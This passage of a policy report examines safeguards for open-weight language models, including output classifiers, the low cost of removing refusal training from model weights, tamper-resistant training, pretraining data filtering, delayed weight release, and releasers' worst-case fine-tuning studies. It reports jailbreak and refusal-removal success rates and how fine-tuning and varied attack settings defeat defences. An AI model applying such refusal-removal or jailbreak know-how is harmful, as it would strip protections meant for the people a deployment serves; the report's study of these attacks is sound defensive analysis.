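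Publishing a guard has benefits that partly offset this. LatchBio could examine each guard separately because it had the weights. When it tested hosted models, it could see that a request had failed but usually not which safeguard had stopped it. A deployer can also use the weights to find a guard's weaknesses before installing it.

### Who gets the protection

A classifier is worth having for a careful deployer facing hostile users. Most such users will probably try a plain request or a jailbreak they found online, and DeepSeek's filter stopped nearly all such attacks. The persistent minority are a bigger problem, and the classifier helps more against them if someone acts on its warnings. Suppose again that each try has a 1.5% chance of success. An attacker with 45 tries succeeds about half the time, but one whose account the bank closes after five tries succeeds only about 7% of the time.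 This assumes the attacker can't easily open new accounts and hasn't practised elsewhere. The remaining risk is acceptable if the worst thing the chatbot could do is write a rude poem about the bank. It may not be if the underlying model could give real help with a biological weapon, and the LatchBio results give little reason to trust a general-purpose guard to prevent that.

A careless deployer gets this protection only if someone else, such as the model's host, supplies it. Hosts differ, as Agarwal found with Kimi K3, so a customer might lose the protection by switching to a cheaper host.

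The classifier gives no protection when an attacker runs a private copy of R1, because the download doesn't include it. Without the classifier, R1 gave unsafe answers to 85.9% of the jailbroken questions.

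## What protects a model whose user wants the safeguards gone?

When an attacker has a private copy of a model, the only possible protection is what the releaser built into the weights before publishing them. Most releasers rely on refusal training, which takes little compute to undo.

### What it costs to remove refusals

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August 2026, and CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, a study for Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested the model's safeguards in simulated scenarios. Simple techniques got past the safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

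*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), a blog post about Anthropic's analysis, describes how the researchers removed a model's refusals by altering a copy of its weights. This took about 2,200 hours of chip time and cost roughly $4,400. The original refused over 90% of clearly harmful requests, while the altered copy refused between 2% and 12% and did no worse on science questions. For comparison, OpenAI used about a thousand times as much chip time to train its larger gpt-oss model.

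The lower figure of $1,200 also cited for GLM-5.3 is Anthropic's estimate for a team that has done such work before. Anthropic's own attempt cost nearly four times as much. Yong and colleagues reported in April 2026 that removing the refusals from Kimi K2.5, an earlier Moonshot model, cost about $500. These figures cover computing but not expertise. Running GLM-5.3 also requires data-centre hardware, though an attacker can rent it.

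As Vonk points out, two of the three techniques are impossible through Anthropic's API, one of them because customers never receive the weights. Much of the contrast with Claude therefore comes from keeping the weights private, so it is weaker evidence of which company trained its model better. Anthropic also competes with Z.ai and has a commercial reason to emphasise the dangers of open weights.

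The altered model is capable. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit for a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier, succeeded 56 times. CAISI judges GLM-5.3 to be about four months behind the best American models on cyber tasks. By either assessment, a group with a few thousand dollars and some expertise can have a strong hacking model that rarely refuses.

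### Modified copies

Most people who want such a model don't even have to pay that, because they can download a copy that someone else has altered. Modified versions of GLM-5.3 were online within days of its release, according to Vonk, joining the thousands of altered models already on public sites.

Much less is known about what people do with these copies. The best-documented harm involves image generators rather than language models. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, has documented offenders using openly released generators, some of them fine-tuned for the purpose, to make sexual images of children. Misuse of text models is harder to trace because a phishing message or malicious code doesn't show which model wrote it.

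Download counts and the number of modified copies are also poor evidence of how much damage removing refusals has caused. Some people want a model without refusals for fiction, security work or research, and others are just curious. The number of modified copies is, however, good evidence that refusals don't last.

### Training a model to resist tampering

Refusals are easy to remove because refusal training leaves most of the model unchanged. A 2023 study by Jain and colleagues found that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain underneath. A model that declines to explain how to culture a pathogen may still have all the knowledge it needs to answer, so an attacker only has to remove the refusal.

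Tamper-resistant training is meant to change the model more deeply. One method, circuit breaking, acts on activations, the numbers a model computes internally while it processes text. For a passage of harmful text, let **a** be the activations of the original model at some layer and **b** those of the model in training. The training pushes this quantity, the cosine of the angle between them, towards zero:

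cos θ = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

When it reaches zero, the new activations point in a direction unrelated to the old ones, and the model can no longer process the harmful text in its usual way. For harmless text, the training keeps **b** close to **a** to preserve the model's ordinary abilities. A related method, latent adversarial training, disturbs the activations to bring out harmful behaviour, then trains the model to behave well despite the disturbance.

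These methods work against many adversarial prompts but do not last long against fine-tuning. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) reviewed earlier work and found that attackers could consistently undo existing techniques within several hundred training steps, and often in far fewer. A step is one small adjustment of the weights after the model processes a batch of text. In their own experiments, circuit breaking quickly stopped working even when they fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles. A deployer could therefore destroy the safeguard by accident while adapting the model to its business.

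Some developers had reported much better results. Qi, Wei and colleagues re-examined such claims in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They found that defences that had seemed durable could fail when someone repeated the same attack with a different random seed, which changes details such as the order of the training examples. Small changes to the attack's settings could also defeat them. In effect, the developers had shown only that their models resisted a few particular attacks.

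If, for example, one in twenty combinations of settings breaks a defence, a developer who tries five at random will find no weakness 77% of the time (0.95^5 ≈ 0.77) and may well publish the defence as robust. An attacker who tries sixty has a 95% chance of finding at least one that works. The attacker also chooses the settings after the defence is public and can't be changed.

O'Brien and colleagues left out TAR, a prominent tamper-resistant training method, because it was expensive and delicate to train. In earlier tests, it had struggled against fine-tuning and made models less fluent and less capable at unrelated tasks. For now, tamper-resistant training might delay an unskilled attacker or add a little to other defences, but the decision to publish a dangerous model shouldn't depend on it.

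### Leaving the knowledge out

A developer can also filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. This filtering happens before pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, when a model learns from a vast collection of text. O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, UK AISI and Oxford University, ran the most thorough public test of this idea. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text, and varied how much biology the filters removed.

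The filter first checks every document against a list of technical terms that a language model extracted from 24,453 papers on risky areas of biology. About 92% of documents contain fewer than two of the terms and are kept without further checks. A small classifier then reads the rest and decides which to remove. It uses less than 1% of the computation needed for training, so the added computation is not a serious obstacle.

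The researchers tried a strong version of the filter that skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more listed terms, over 8% of the collection. A weaker version did the same for most of the training but used the classifier in the final stage, when models learn from especially useful text. In that stage, the classifier kept nearly half of the documents the word list had flagged.

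The researchers tested what the models had learned with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. The original test is easy to game, since always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46%, while random guessing should score 25%. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also ran a version in which the model judged each answer separately, so it couldn't compare them.

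On this second version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice version, they scored lower than the unfiltered model, though circuit breaking lowered scores slightly further. Scores for general knowledge outside biology, common sense and reading comprehension didn't noticeably drop.

The filtered models did best when the researchers tried to teach them the missing material. These models still resisted after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of the risky biology papers, more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the earlier defences had withstood.

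| What the attacker does | Filtered model | Model with circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Asks directly | Knows little | Knows little |
| Fine-tunes on harmless text | Unaffected | Recovers quickly |
| Fine-tunes on risky biology papers | Resists for up to 10,000 steps | Recovers much sooner |
| Supplies a text containing the answer | Uses it | Mostly fails to use it |
| Fine-tunes and supplies the text | Uses it | Uses it |

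The last two rows show the main weakness, which is that a filtered model can still answer from a paper that someone pastes in or that it finds with a search tool. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model helped with this, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can find the right paper may not need much help from the model. That seems true of a single fact, but less so of a long project in which the model has to combine many papers and correct the person's mistakes.

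The researchers also tried replacing the missing knowledge with falsehoods. They used a language model to rewrite the risky papers with errors, some subtle and some blatant, and added the results to the training data. This didn't clearly improve on filtering alone, and fine-tuning on the false papers often raised the models' scores. The researchers suspect that the models learned enough vocabulary, even from wrong biology, to guess better.

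The computing for ten thousand steps is cheap. The fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, which would cost around $70 at the $2 an hour per chip implied by Anthropic's figures for GLM-5.3. A larger model would cost more, but anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run twenty thousand. Good training text is harder to get. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and they cover only relatively harmless material. Somebody trying to restore dangerous knowledge would need experts to collect and check the text, and those experts might not need the model.

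OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss is less encouraging. It filtered dangerous biological material from the model's training data, reusing a filter built for GPT-4o. OpenAI then fine-tuned the model to test how dangerous an attacker could make it, and concluded that gpt-oss might be marginally better at biology than other open models. We can't tell how much the filter helped, because OpenAI didn't publish results for an otherwise identical model without it. The result is also hard to compare with EleutherAI's, because gpt-oss is far larger than EleutherAI's models, can reason at length, and had web access in some of the tests. Still, it suggests that filtering the training data of a large, capable model may leave the model with plenty of useful biology. Companies also disclose little about what they filter. O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the leading developers that mentioned filtering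 had given precise details of what they removed or how they measured the effect.

The researchers' own models are fully documented but weak. They were never trained to hold a conversation, and the researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model got half of the WMDP-Bio questions right. A stronger model might infer some of the facts that were filtered out from the biology it is allowed to learn. Finding out would require training a much larger model twice, with and without the filter, which few organisations can afford.

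### Why this suits biology better than hacking

An attacker can remove a model's refusals with a small number of examples because refusing is a general behavior. A model trained to comply with a hundred varied requests will usually comply with the next one too, since it already has the knowledge to answer. But teaching a model the properties of one virus teaches it little about another, so an attacker who wants to restore a whole field of missing knowledge has to supply most of it.

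Filtering training data has worked poorly when the aim was to change how polite or compliant a model is. Two other research groups trained models on text with toxic or generally harmful material removed, and after safety training those models were sometimes easier to jailbreak than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues think filtering works better for precise scientific knowledge because that knowledge comes from a small number of documents, whereas a model needs no special information to be rude or obliging. Their explanation is speculative, but it fits the results so far.

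Hacking seems to fall between the two. It depends on specialist knowledge, but much of that knowledge is ordinary programming. If a developer removed everything useful for finding flaws in software, the model couldn't fix them either and probably couldn't write good code, and few companies would release such a model.

A model can also learn hacking by practice. When an exploit works, the target program does something it shouldn't, and a computer can check for this automatically, thousands of times a day. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 this way, on cyber tasks in controlled environments. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai improved the model's coding and its work as an agent solely by fine-tuning GLM-5.2. In Anthropic's test on 100 open-source software tasks, GLM-5.2 never took full control of the target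 program, while GLM-5.3 did so 4% of the time and Mythos Preview 6%.

Practising biology is far slower than practising hacking. A computer can't check whether a virus would grow in a flask, so a model can't run through thousands of attempts overnight and learn from the results. An attacker can therefore generate much of the training data for missing hacking skill with a computer, but depends on documents to restore missing biology. Better simulations or automated laboratories would weaken this protection.

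Moonshot's Kimi K3 may be an accidental example of how missing training data limits a model. It did well on general tests but scored only 32% on ExploitBench, CAISI's measure of how far a model gets in building an exploit, according to NIST, the standards agency that runs CAISI. The White House science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot of training K3 on the answers of Anthropic's Fable model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that, if the accusation is true, K3 would have received few examples of advanced hacking, because Anthropic's classifiers block them. The accusation is unproven, and the low score could have other explanations. The gap among open models soon closed anyway, when GLM-5.3 scored 61.1% on the same CAISI test about two months later.

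Moonshot deliberately reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability as fears of AI-assisted hacking grew, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The filtered model reportedly scored 81.0% on an exploit test, compared with 90.5% for an unfiltered version. If these scores are accurate, the filtered model kept about nine-tenths of the unfiltered model's score. Moonshot announced the model before publishing the weights, so nobody outside the company could check its results at that point, as Maier notes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026).

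Moonshot also probably filtered at a later stage of training than EleutherAI did. Maier describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with more training, mostly reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for success. Removing hacking material from this later training would have left K3's original knowledge in place. An attacker who wanted the missing skill could resume the training with hacking tasks, starting from a model that is already an excellent programmer. That would take much more expertise and computing power than removing refusals, so the filtering might still deter small groups, but it gives little protection against a state or a large criminal organisation.

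It also doesn't make the model more likely to refuse, as FAR.AI's high attack success rates on K3.1 Pro show. But Moonshot gave up some performance it could have advertised, and the reduction applies to every downloaded copy, including those without refusals. Few other developers of open models have done even this much to limit hacking.

### Releasing the weights later

A company can also keep the external safeguards in force for longer by offering the model as a hosted service before publishing the weights. While the model is only available as a hosted service, the company can still fix problems that its staff or outside testers find.

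Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks after the August launch. Baptista and Chen report that the company also added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Of these measures, only the refusal training is part of the weights, and Anthropic's researchers removed its effect.

Two weeks is long enough to discover that a model is more dangerous than expected, but too short for the world to prepare. Anthropic gave early access to Mythos Preview to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. After a flaw is found, someone has to write a fix and then millions of people have to install it. About four months passed between Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview and Z.ai's launch of GLM-5.3. A releaser that wanted to give defenders a comparable head start would have to wait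 for months, and competitors might publish a similar model in the meantime.

Waiting also hurts defenders. Z.ai argues that advanced tools should be available to volunteers who maintain open-source software and to small security teams, as well as to the partners of a few large companies. A hosted service that vets its customers could reach many of these people before the weights are public, but not those who can't send sensitive code to someone else's server.

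A delay before a model's weights are released can be useful for safety testing even when it happens for other reasons. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a hosted service before releasing the weights in July, and *Kimi K3* attributes the gap to the need to settle technical details with the companies that would run the model. UK AISI and CAISI used the same period to test its hacking skills. For K3.1 Pro, Moonshot promised the weights by 4 November, eleven days after the announcement. Since releasers often need a week or two for technical work anyway, giving testers access during that time adds little burden.

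The delay protects people after publication only if the company is prepared to act on what it learns from testing. It could retrain the model with more of the dangerous material removed, wait until defenders have fixed the flaws that the model can exploit, or keep the weights private. If testing finds a serious danger and the company publishes on schedule anyway, the delay only postpones attackers' access to the model.

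## What do releasers test, and what do they leave to others?

OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab each trained the refusals out of their own open-weight models before release to find out what an attacker could do. Both concluded that publishing the models would add little risk, and left developers to add further safeguards. DeepSeek's model card for its V4 models contains no safety results.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

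Releasers such as Google and Meta had mostly estimated the risk of misuse by measuring how often the finished model refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI researchers Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) object that this tests only the version the company publishes, which an attacker can change. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, they modified the model as an attacker might.

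The researchers imagined a skilled group with a computing budget of at least a million dollars that could train an existing model further but couldn't train such a model from scratch. They rewarded the larger gpt-oss model for complying with harmful requests, which brought its refusals close to zero without making it worse at science questions. They also trained one version to be as good as possible at the biology relevant to weapons, and another at hacking. They trained the biology version to search the web and to work with laboratory protocols into which another model had inserted mistakes. They trained the hacking version on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver breaks into a program to find a hidden piece of text.

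Under OpenAI's rules, a model has "High" capability in biology if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The company has no direct test of that, so it compares models with human scientists on related tasks.

| Biology test | Human score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Written questions on the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% (experts) | Above |
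| Solving problems in virology experiments | 40% (average) | Above |
| Multiple-choice questions on hands-on knowledge | 63% (a strong expert), 80% (the experts' most common answers) | Between the two |
| Correcting errors in published lab protocols | 42% (median expert) | Below |
| Correcting errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% (a strong expert) | Below |

The released model scored zero on the first test because it refused to answer, so the score greatly understated its knowledge. Both tests on which the fine-tuned version fell short involve working out what went wrong in a laboratory procedure.

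Wallace and colleagues compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below High. The fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on one of their own biology tests and lower on the others. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests, on which the fine-tuned model roughly matched o3 and beat DeepSeek's R1-0528 by about 3 to 5 points. OpenAI had not fine-tuned any of the rival open models, so comparisons with them probably exaggerate how much gpt-oss added to what attackers could already download.

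Fine-tuning for hacking achieved very little. On professional-level challenges, the hacking version finished 3 points behind o3, even with 12 tries at each. No model completed any of five simulated network attacks unaided. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up too early, and these weaknesses lessen from one generation of models to the next. Less than a year later, Kimi K3 completed a different simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. A releaser can't assume that a newer model would gain as little from the same training.

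The researchers also found some evidence that filtering biology data out of gpt-oss's training did not greatly reduce its biology ability. OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets, yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained on the full amount. The two models differ in other ways, but a large effect should still have shown up in this comparison.

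### What METR accepted and what it questioned

OpenAI asked three outside parties to review its method: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang, and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR received an early draft of the paper, details of the training data and results from a fine-tuned o4-mini. OpenAI would consider only recommendations that concerned catastrophic risk and that it could carry out within 14 business days. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights.

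METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. It judged that OpenAI had implemented five of the urgent ones and part of the sixth. For example, OpenAI had corrected a version of the published-protocols test that overstated the models' ability, and had added the protocols with deliberate mistakes to the training data. But it ran only two of the six tests that METR proposed adding. METR's table lists eight of the 17 recommendations as implemented, while OpenAI counts nine.

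The urgent recommendation that OpenAI only partly followed was to publish clear criteria for rating a model High. Clear criteria matter because o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of OpenAI's four earlier biology tests, all except the published-protocols test, so a future model's rating could depend heavily on that one test. The reviewers also recommended dropping that test because it covers real laboratory work imperfectly, but OpenAI kept it because removing it would have left a large gap. OpenAI told METR that it had fixed internal thresholds for biology in advance, but didn't share them. Outsiders can see that gpt-oss did worse than the experts on this test, but not how well it would have had to do for OpenAI to keep the weights private.

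METR also points to a case that OpenAI's study left out. A biology start-up might retrain gpt-oss extensively for its own research and publish the retrained model. An attacker could then start from a model that already contains much more biological knowledge than the one OpenAI tested.

METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its review before publication. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a comparison of how the draft and published versions of the paper discussed thresholds, though it says its conclusions did not change. METR still disagreed with OpenAI in public, which most releasers' outside testers don't have a chance to do.

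### How Thinking Machines Lab tested Inkling

Thinking Machines Lab tested a wider range of harms than OpenAI's fine-tuning study did but published much less detail. Its own staff tested Inkling and a smaller version, Inkling-Small, for knowledge of weapons and hacking and the ability to use it. They also tested plain harmful requests, misuse of the models as agents, and harmful prompts paired with harmless lookalikes in 17 languages, using text, images and audio.

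Four outside organisations then tested Inkling before release:

- Scale AI looked for general misuse that violated the company's rules for the model.
- Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, including those about suicide and eating disorders.
- FAR.AI tested Inkling's abilities in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
- Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, looked for scheming and sabotage.

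Thinking Machines Lab reports that none of them found abilities that would meaningfully add to the risk from existing open-weight models, or safeguards meaningfully weaker than those models have. The safeguard comparison uses a low standard, because attackers easily got past the safeguards of the other open models.

For its worst-case study, the company fine-tuned both models to comply with harmful requests and repeated its tests on weapons and hacking. The altered models gave no new help and remained comparable to other open models. As the company describes it, the study removed the refusals but, unlike OpenAI's, didn't teach the models more biology or hacking. It therefore covers an attacker who wants the models' existing knowledge and is less informative about one with a million dollars to spend on improving them.

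OpenAI published no scores from the worst-case study or the outside tests, so readers have to trust its summary, though they can check parts of its reasoning against its charts and METR's review.

### Releases with less to go on

The V4 model card from DeepSeek (2026) covers the models' design, licence, intended uses and training data, but includes no safety tests or advice on safeguards. DeepSeek may have run tests that it didn't publish. People outside the company had to find out how easily V4's safeguards fail.

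Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Such a framework sets out which dangers a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, tested the model and found that it refused none of the offensive hacking tasks or the biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. These tasks probably looked more like ordinary professional work than the openly malicious requests that GLM-5.2 mostly refused in CAISI's test. Z.ai was more careful with GLM-5.3 two months later, finishing its safety evaluations before publishing the weights, so a company's practice with one model doesn't reliably predict its practice with the next.

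### Judging a model by what is already available

OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab both relied on marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what existing models and tools already allow. This is sensible for a single release, because if attackers can already download an equally capable model, keeping a new one private prevents little harm and denies honest users its benefits. Wallace and colleagues gave marginal risk more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases because the company can do little once the weights are released.

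Measuring a model's added risk against existing open models is a problem because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. This can happen quickly. When OpenAI began assessing gpt-oss, its main comparison was DeepSeek's R1-0528, but before the assessment finished, Alibaba released Qwen3 Thinking and Moonshot released Kimi K2. OpenAI added both to the comparison and found that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the level open models had already reached. If OpenAI had made its decision before those two releases, the same model would have seemed to add more risk.

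Small additions can also accumulate. SecureBio measured a lead of about 4 points for gpt-oss over R1-0528 on a biology test. Suppose releasers regard a 4-point lead as negligible. If ten companies each publish a model 4 points better than the last, open models improve by 40 points, even though each release counted as negligible. Wallace and colleagues recognise this danger and advise releasers to consider absolute risk too, meaning how much harm the model could do regardless of what else is available.

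The increases need not be small, because one releaser can raise the baseline for everyone. On the exploit-building test that UK AISI and CAISI used, GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at hacking in June 2026, scored 24%. GLM-5.3 later scored 61.1%. Releasing a model that scored 50% would have more than doubled the open-weight record in June 2026. After GLM-5.3, the company releasing it could truthfully report that it was 11 points behind a model anyone could download. Nobody can withdraw GLM-5.3, so the baseline won't come back down.

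Test scores also don't measure how easy a model is to use. If a model knows as much biology as its rivals but runs on a laptop, more people can use that knowledge. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that ease of running or fine-tuning could matter, but they fine-tuned only the larger gpt-oss model, not the smaller one, which fits on many laptops. Thinking Machines Lab considered whether Inkling's accessibility, ease of customisation, or ability to handle images and audio would make harmful abilities easier to use.

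An absolute limit would stop a company from contributing to the rise once its models became too dangerous. OpenAI's High threshold is such a limit, though outsiders can't see exactly where it lies. Thinking Machines Lab says that showing a model doesn't advance dangerous abilities is "important but not sufficient", but the other considerations it lists for Inkling are also mostly comparisons with existing models. The lab has promised a fuller framework, including conditions under which it would stop a release.

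If one company holds back a model because of an absolute limit and a competitor has no such limit, attackers can download the competitor's model instead. The cautious company still avoids setting the new baseline itself, and open models would approach dangerous levels more slowly if several leading releasers adopted similar limits. OpenAI's researchers expect that even small open models may eventually reach the High capability level if progress continues at its current pace.

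### What releasers tell developers to add

The gpt-oss model card advises that some developers will need extra safeguards but doesn't name a classifier. OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard nearly three months later. Thinking Machines Lab suggests Llama Guard, along with rate limits, monitoring and testing for each use. DeepSeek gave more practical advice with R1 in 2025, recommending that anyone who offered the model as a service build a risk control system like DeepSeek's.

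| | gpt-oss | Inkling | DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested classifier or filter | None named | Llama Guard, no version given | Keyword list, then review by a second model | None |
| Settings | None | None | Full instructions for the reviewing model | None |
| Results with the filter on | None | None | Yes | None |
| Weaknesses a deployer should know about | Users can override standing instructions; the reasoning may break safety rules | Role-play, indirect requests, long conversations | High rate of unsafe answers to jailbreaks | None listed |

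Suppose the bank from earlier sections wants to use Inkling in its customer chat. The model card advises adding a classifier such as Llama Guard but doesn't specify the version, categories or threshold. It also doesn't estimate how many harmful answers would get through or how many honest customers would be turned away. The original Llama Guard processes only text, while Inkling also accepts images and audio. In LatchBio's test, Llama Guard 4 refused more than half of routine biology tasks, so a biotech company that followed the same advice might soon have to remove the classifier.

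The advice on gpt-oss is vaguer about tools but more useful about the models' weaknesses. Many deployers try to control a chatbot through instructions in the system message. In one of OpenAI's tests, users tried to trick the models into breaking such an instruction. The larger gpt-oss model still followed it 78.0% of the time and the smaller one 63.9%, compared with 91.7% for o4-mini. OpenAI warns that system messages may do less to prevent jailbreaks in gpt-oss. A bank can learn from this not to depend on an instruction like "never discuss other customers' accounts". OpenAI also warns developers against showing users the models' unfiltered reasoning, because it didn't train that reasoning to follow its safety rules.

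However, the same model card could make the bank overconfident. OpenAI described the two gpt-oss models as relatively robust to "known jailbreaks", and a busy developer could easily miss the word "known". When OpenAI inserted such jailbreaks into harmful requests, both models gave safe answers 96% to 99% of the time. But Cisco's conversational attack, which any customer with a chat window could attempt, succeeded about 40% of the time against the smaller model.

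Developers have trouble turning general advice into a working system. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening on AI openness and safety, describes how they struggle to choose policies, find tools that suit their products, and get guidance for their own languages and legal systems. At the time, most safeguards for language models worked only in English or a few other languages. The participants proposed a "cookbook" for adding safety filters.

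A releaser could provide much of this in its model card. It could pick one classifier, give the exact version and settings, and publish the attack success rate and the false positive rate with the classifier on and off. DeepSeek did most of this for R1. The results wouldn't carry over perfectly to every product, but they would give deployers a baseline for their own tests.

It would also save a lot of duplicated work, because proper testing takes more effort than a small company might expect. If the bank tries 100 adversarial prompts and none succeeds, the true success rate could still be about 3%, since an attack that works 3% of the time would fail 100 times in a row about once in 20 (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05). Ruling out a rate above 0.3% would take about 1,000 prompts, all of them unsuccessful, and the result would cover only the kinds of attack the bank had tried. A releaser can run those tests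 once for everybody and leave each deployer to test what is particular to its own product.

### What the licences require

Inkling and gpt-oss use the Apache 2.0 licence, and DeepSeek V4 uses the MIT licence. Both licences let people use, change and sell the model under simple conditions, such as keeping the copyright notice. Neither licence requires a classifier, a safety test or a report of misuse. OpenAI adds a usage policy for gpt-oss.

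Licences with use restrictions, such as the one for Meta's Llama, forbid certain harmful uses. This gives the releaser grounds to act against a company that breaks the rules, but forbidding a use doesn't require the company to install a safeguard. A deployer that leaves its chatbot unprotected might never use the model for a forbidden purpose itself, even if its customers do. A licence could instead require anyone who offers the model to the public to screen inputs and outputs. Companies with lawyers would probably comply with that condition, although attackers would ignore it.

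The rules can also depend on how someone gets the model. DeepSeek's terms of service apply to customers who use V4 through its own service, while those who download the weights have only the MIT licence to follow. Hosts may add their own terms. On its page for DeepSeek V4 Pro, NVIDIA (2026) makes users responsible for "implementing guardrails as well as other safety mechanisms" before deployment, advice that DeepSeek's model card doesn't give. For Inkling, NVIDIA (2026) repeats Thinking Machines Lab's recommendations on filtering and monitoring. NVIDIA also applies its own model agreement to both models.

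### Do hosts and deployers add classifiers?

Some hosts filter content for their customers. By default, Microsoft filters both prompts and answers for the text models on Foundry, its cloud service for running AI models. The filter blocks hateful, violent, sexual and self-harm content it rates medium severity or higher, and a separate detector looks for jailbreaks in prompts. Defaults like this protect the users of careless deployers. But the filter has no separate category for hacking or biology, and for two of Meta's Llama models that accept images, it checks only the text.

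Customers can also switch the filter off when they set up a model or later. Microsoft's *Guardrails & controls for Models sold by Azure (classic)* warns that for some models, the filter doesn't run if the developer connects through a programming interface other than Microsoft's standard one. A developer could choose that interface for technical reasons and lose the protection unintentionally. Microsoft may also charge separately for filtering, which gives customers a small reason to turn it off.

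Other hosts leave filtering to the customer, as the outside company that hosted Kimi K3 did in Agarwal's audit.

Much less is known about deployers who run models on their own machines. *Silent Brothers*, a study by SentinelLABS (a security company's research team) and the internet-scanning firm Censys, found 175,000 publicly accessible machines running open models through Ollama, a popular program for running models locally. About 23,000 of these machines accounted for most of the activity over 293 days of scanning. Nearly half of all the machines had models set up to use tools, for example to run code. None of the machines had the safeguards and monitoring that a commercial platform would supply by default.

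At least 201 of the machines, or about 0.1%, used instructions that explicitly removed the model's safety guardrails, SecurityWeek reports. The share running without guardrails may be higher, because a machine's owner can also remove refusals by loading an altered model. More than half of the machines were on fixed-line telecom networks, which include home broadband, so many probably belonged to hobbyists rather than companies with customers. The scan also missed any deployer that had secured its machines properly. It shows that many people run models carelessly, but not what share of commercial products have classifiers.

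No published survey appears to have measured that share. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026), which introduces a new open classifier, describes guardrails as "standard infrastructure" but gives no adoption figure. That description may be true of large companies but not small ones. Download counts for classifiers wouldn't show the share either, since one download can protect a million users or go unused. Hosts could supply better figures. Microsoft, for example, could publish how many of its customers turn off the default filter.

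## Who should answer for misuse?

Releasers advise downstream developers to add safeguards, but some developers never do. If someone then uses the model to defraud or injure a stranger, nearly everyone agrees that the person who misused it is to blame. They disagree about who else should answer for the harm, and whether that means accepting blame, compensating the victim, or having a duty to take precautions beforehand. A party can owe compensation without deserving much blame, as when an employer pays for an accident that an employee caused by driving carelessly on the job.

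People can be blamed for an outcome only if they had some influence over it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*. The provider of a closed model has a great deal of influence, because it trains the model, runs it and can close accounts. Publishing the weights spreads that influence among the releaser, modifiers, hosts, deployers and users, and each of them can point to somebody else who could have stopped the harm.

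### The case for the deployer

The best-known argument against holding releasers responsible for misuse comes from the computer scientist Andrew Ng. He made it in 2024, while California's legislature was debating SB 1047, a safety bill for the largest AI models that the governor later vetoed. *Blenders Versus Bombs* (Ng, 2024) compares an AI model to an electric motor. The same motor can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and nobody can tell whether a blender is safe by examining its motor. If the law made motor manufacturers pay for every harmful use, they would close down or make motors too small to be useful. We might have fewer guided bombs, but we would lose the dialysis machines too. Ng concludes that governments should regulate applications rather than the underlying technology.

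The comparison depends on what each party can know. *Mapping AI Policy* (2026), a guide for policymakers from the legal research institute LawAI, points out that the same ability lets a model write phishing emails and marketing copy. Whoever releases a model can't know which of these a stranger will want. A garden shop with a chatbot knows its customers ask about lawnmowers, so a request for a message that appears to come from a bank should stand out.

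Deployers also control more of what happens. *Responsibility follows control* (Buytaert, 2026) argues that whoever builds a product decides which data and tools the model can reach, which actions need a person's approval and what the system logs. A model may write a command that deletes a database, but the command runs only if somebody gave the system permission. Buytaert, who founded the open-source website software Drupal, compares this to a fraudulent website built with Drupal's code, for which the site's owner is responsible, not the Drupal project. The deployer also usually earns the money from its product, so it seems fair for it to pay for the product's risks.

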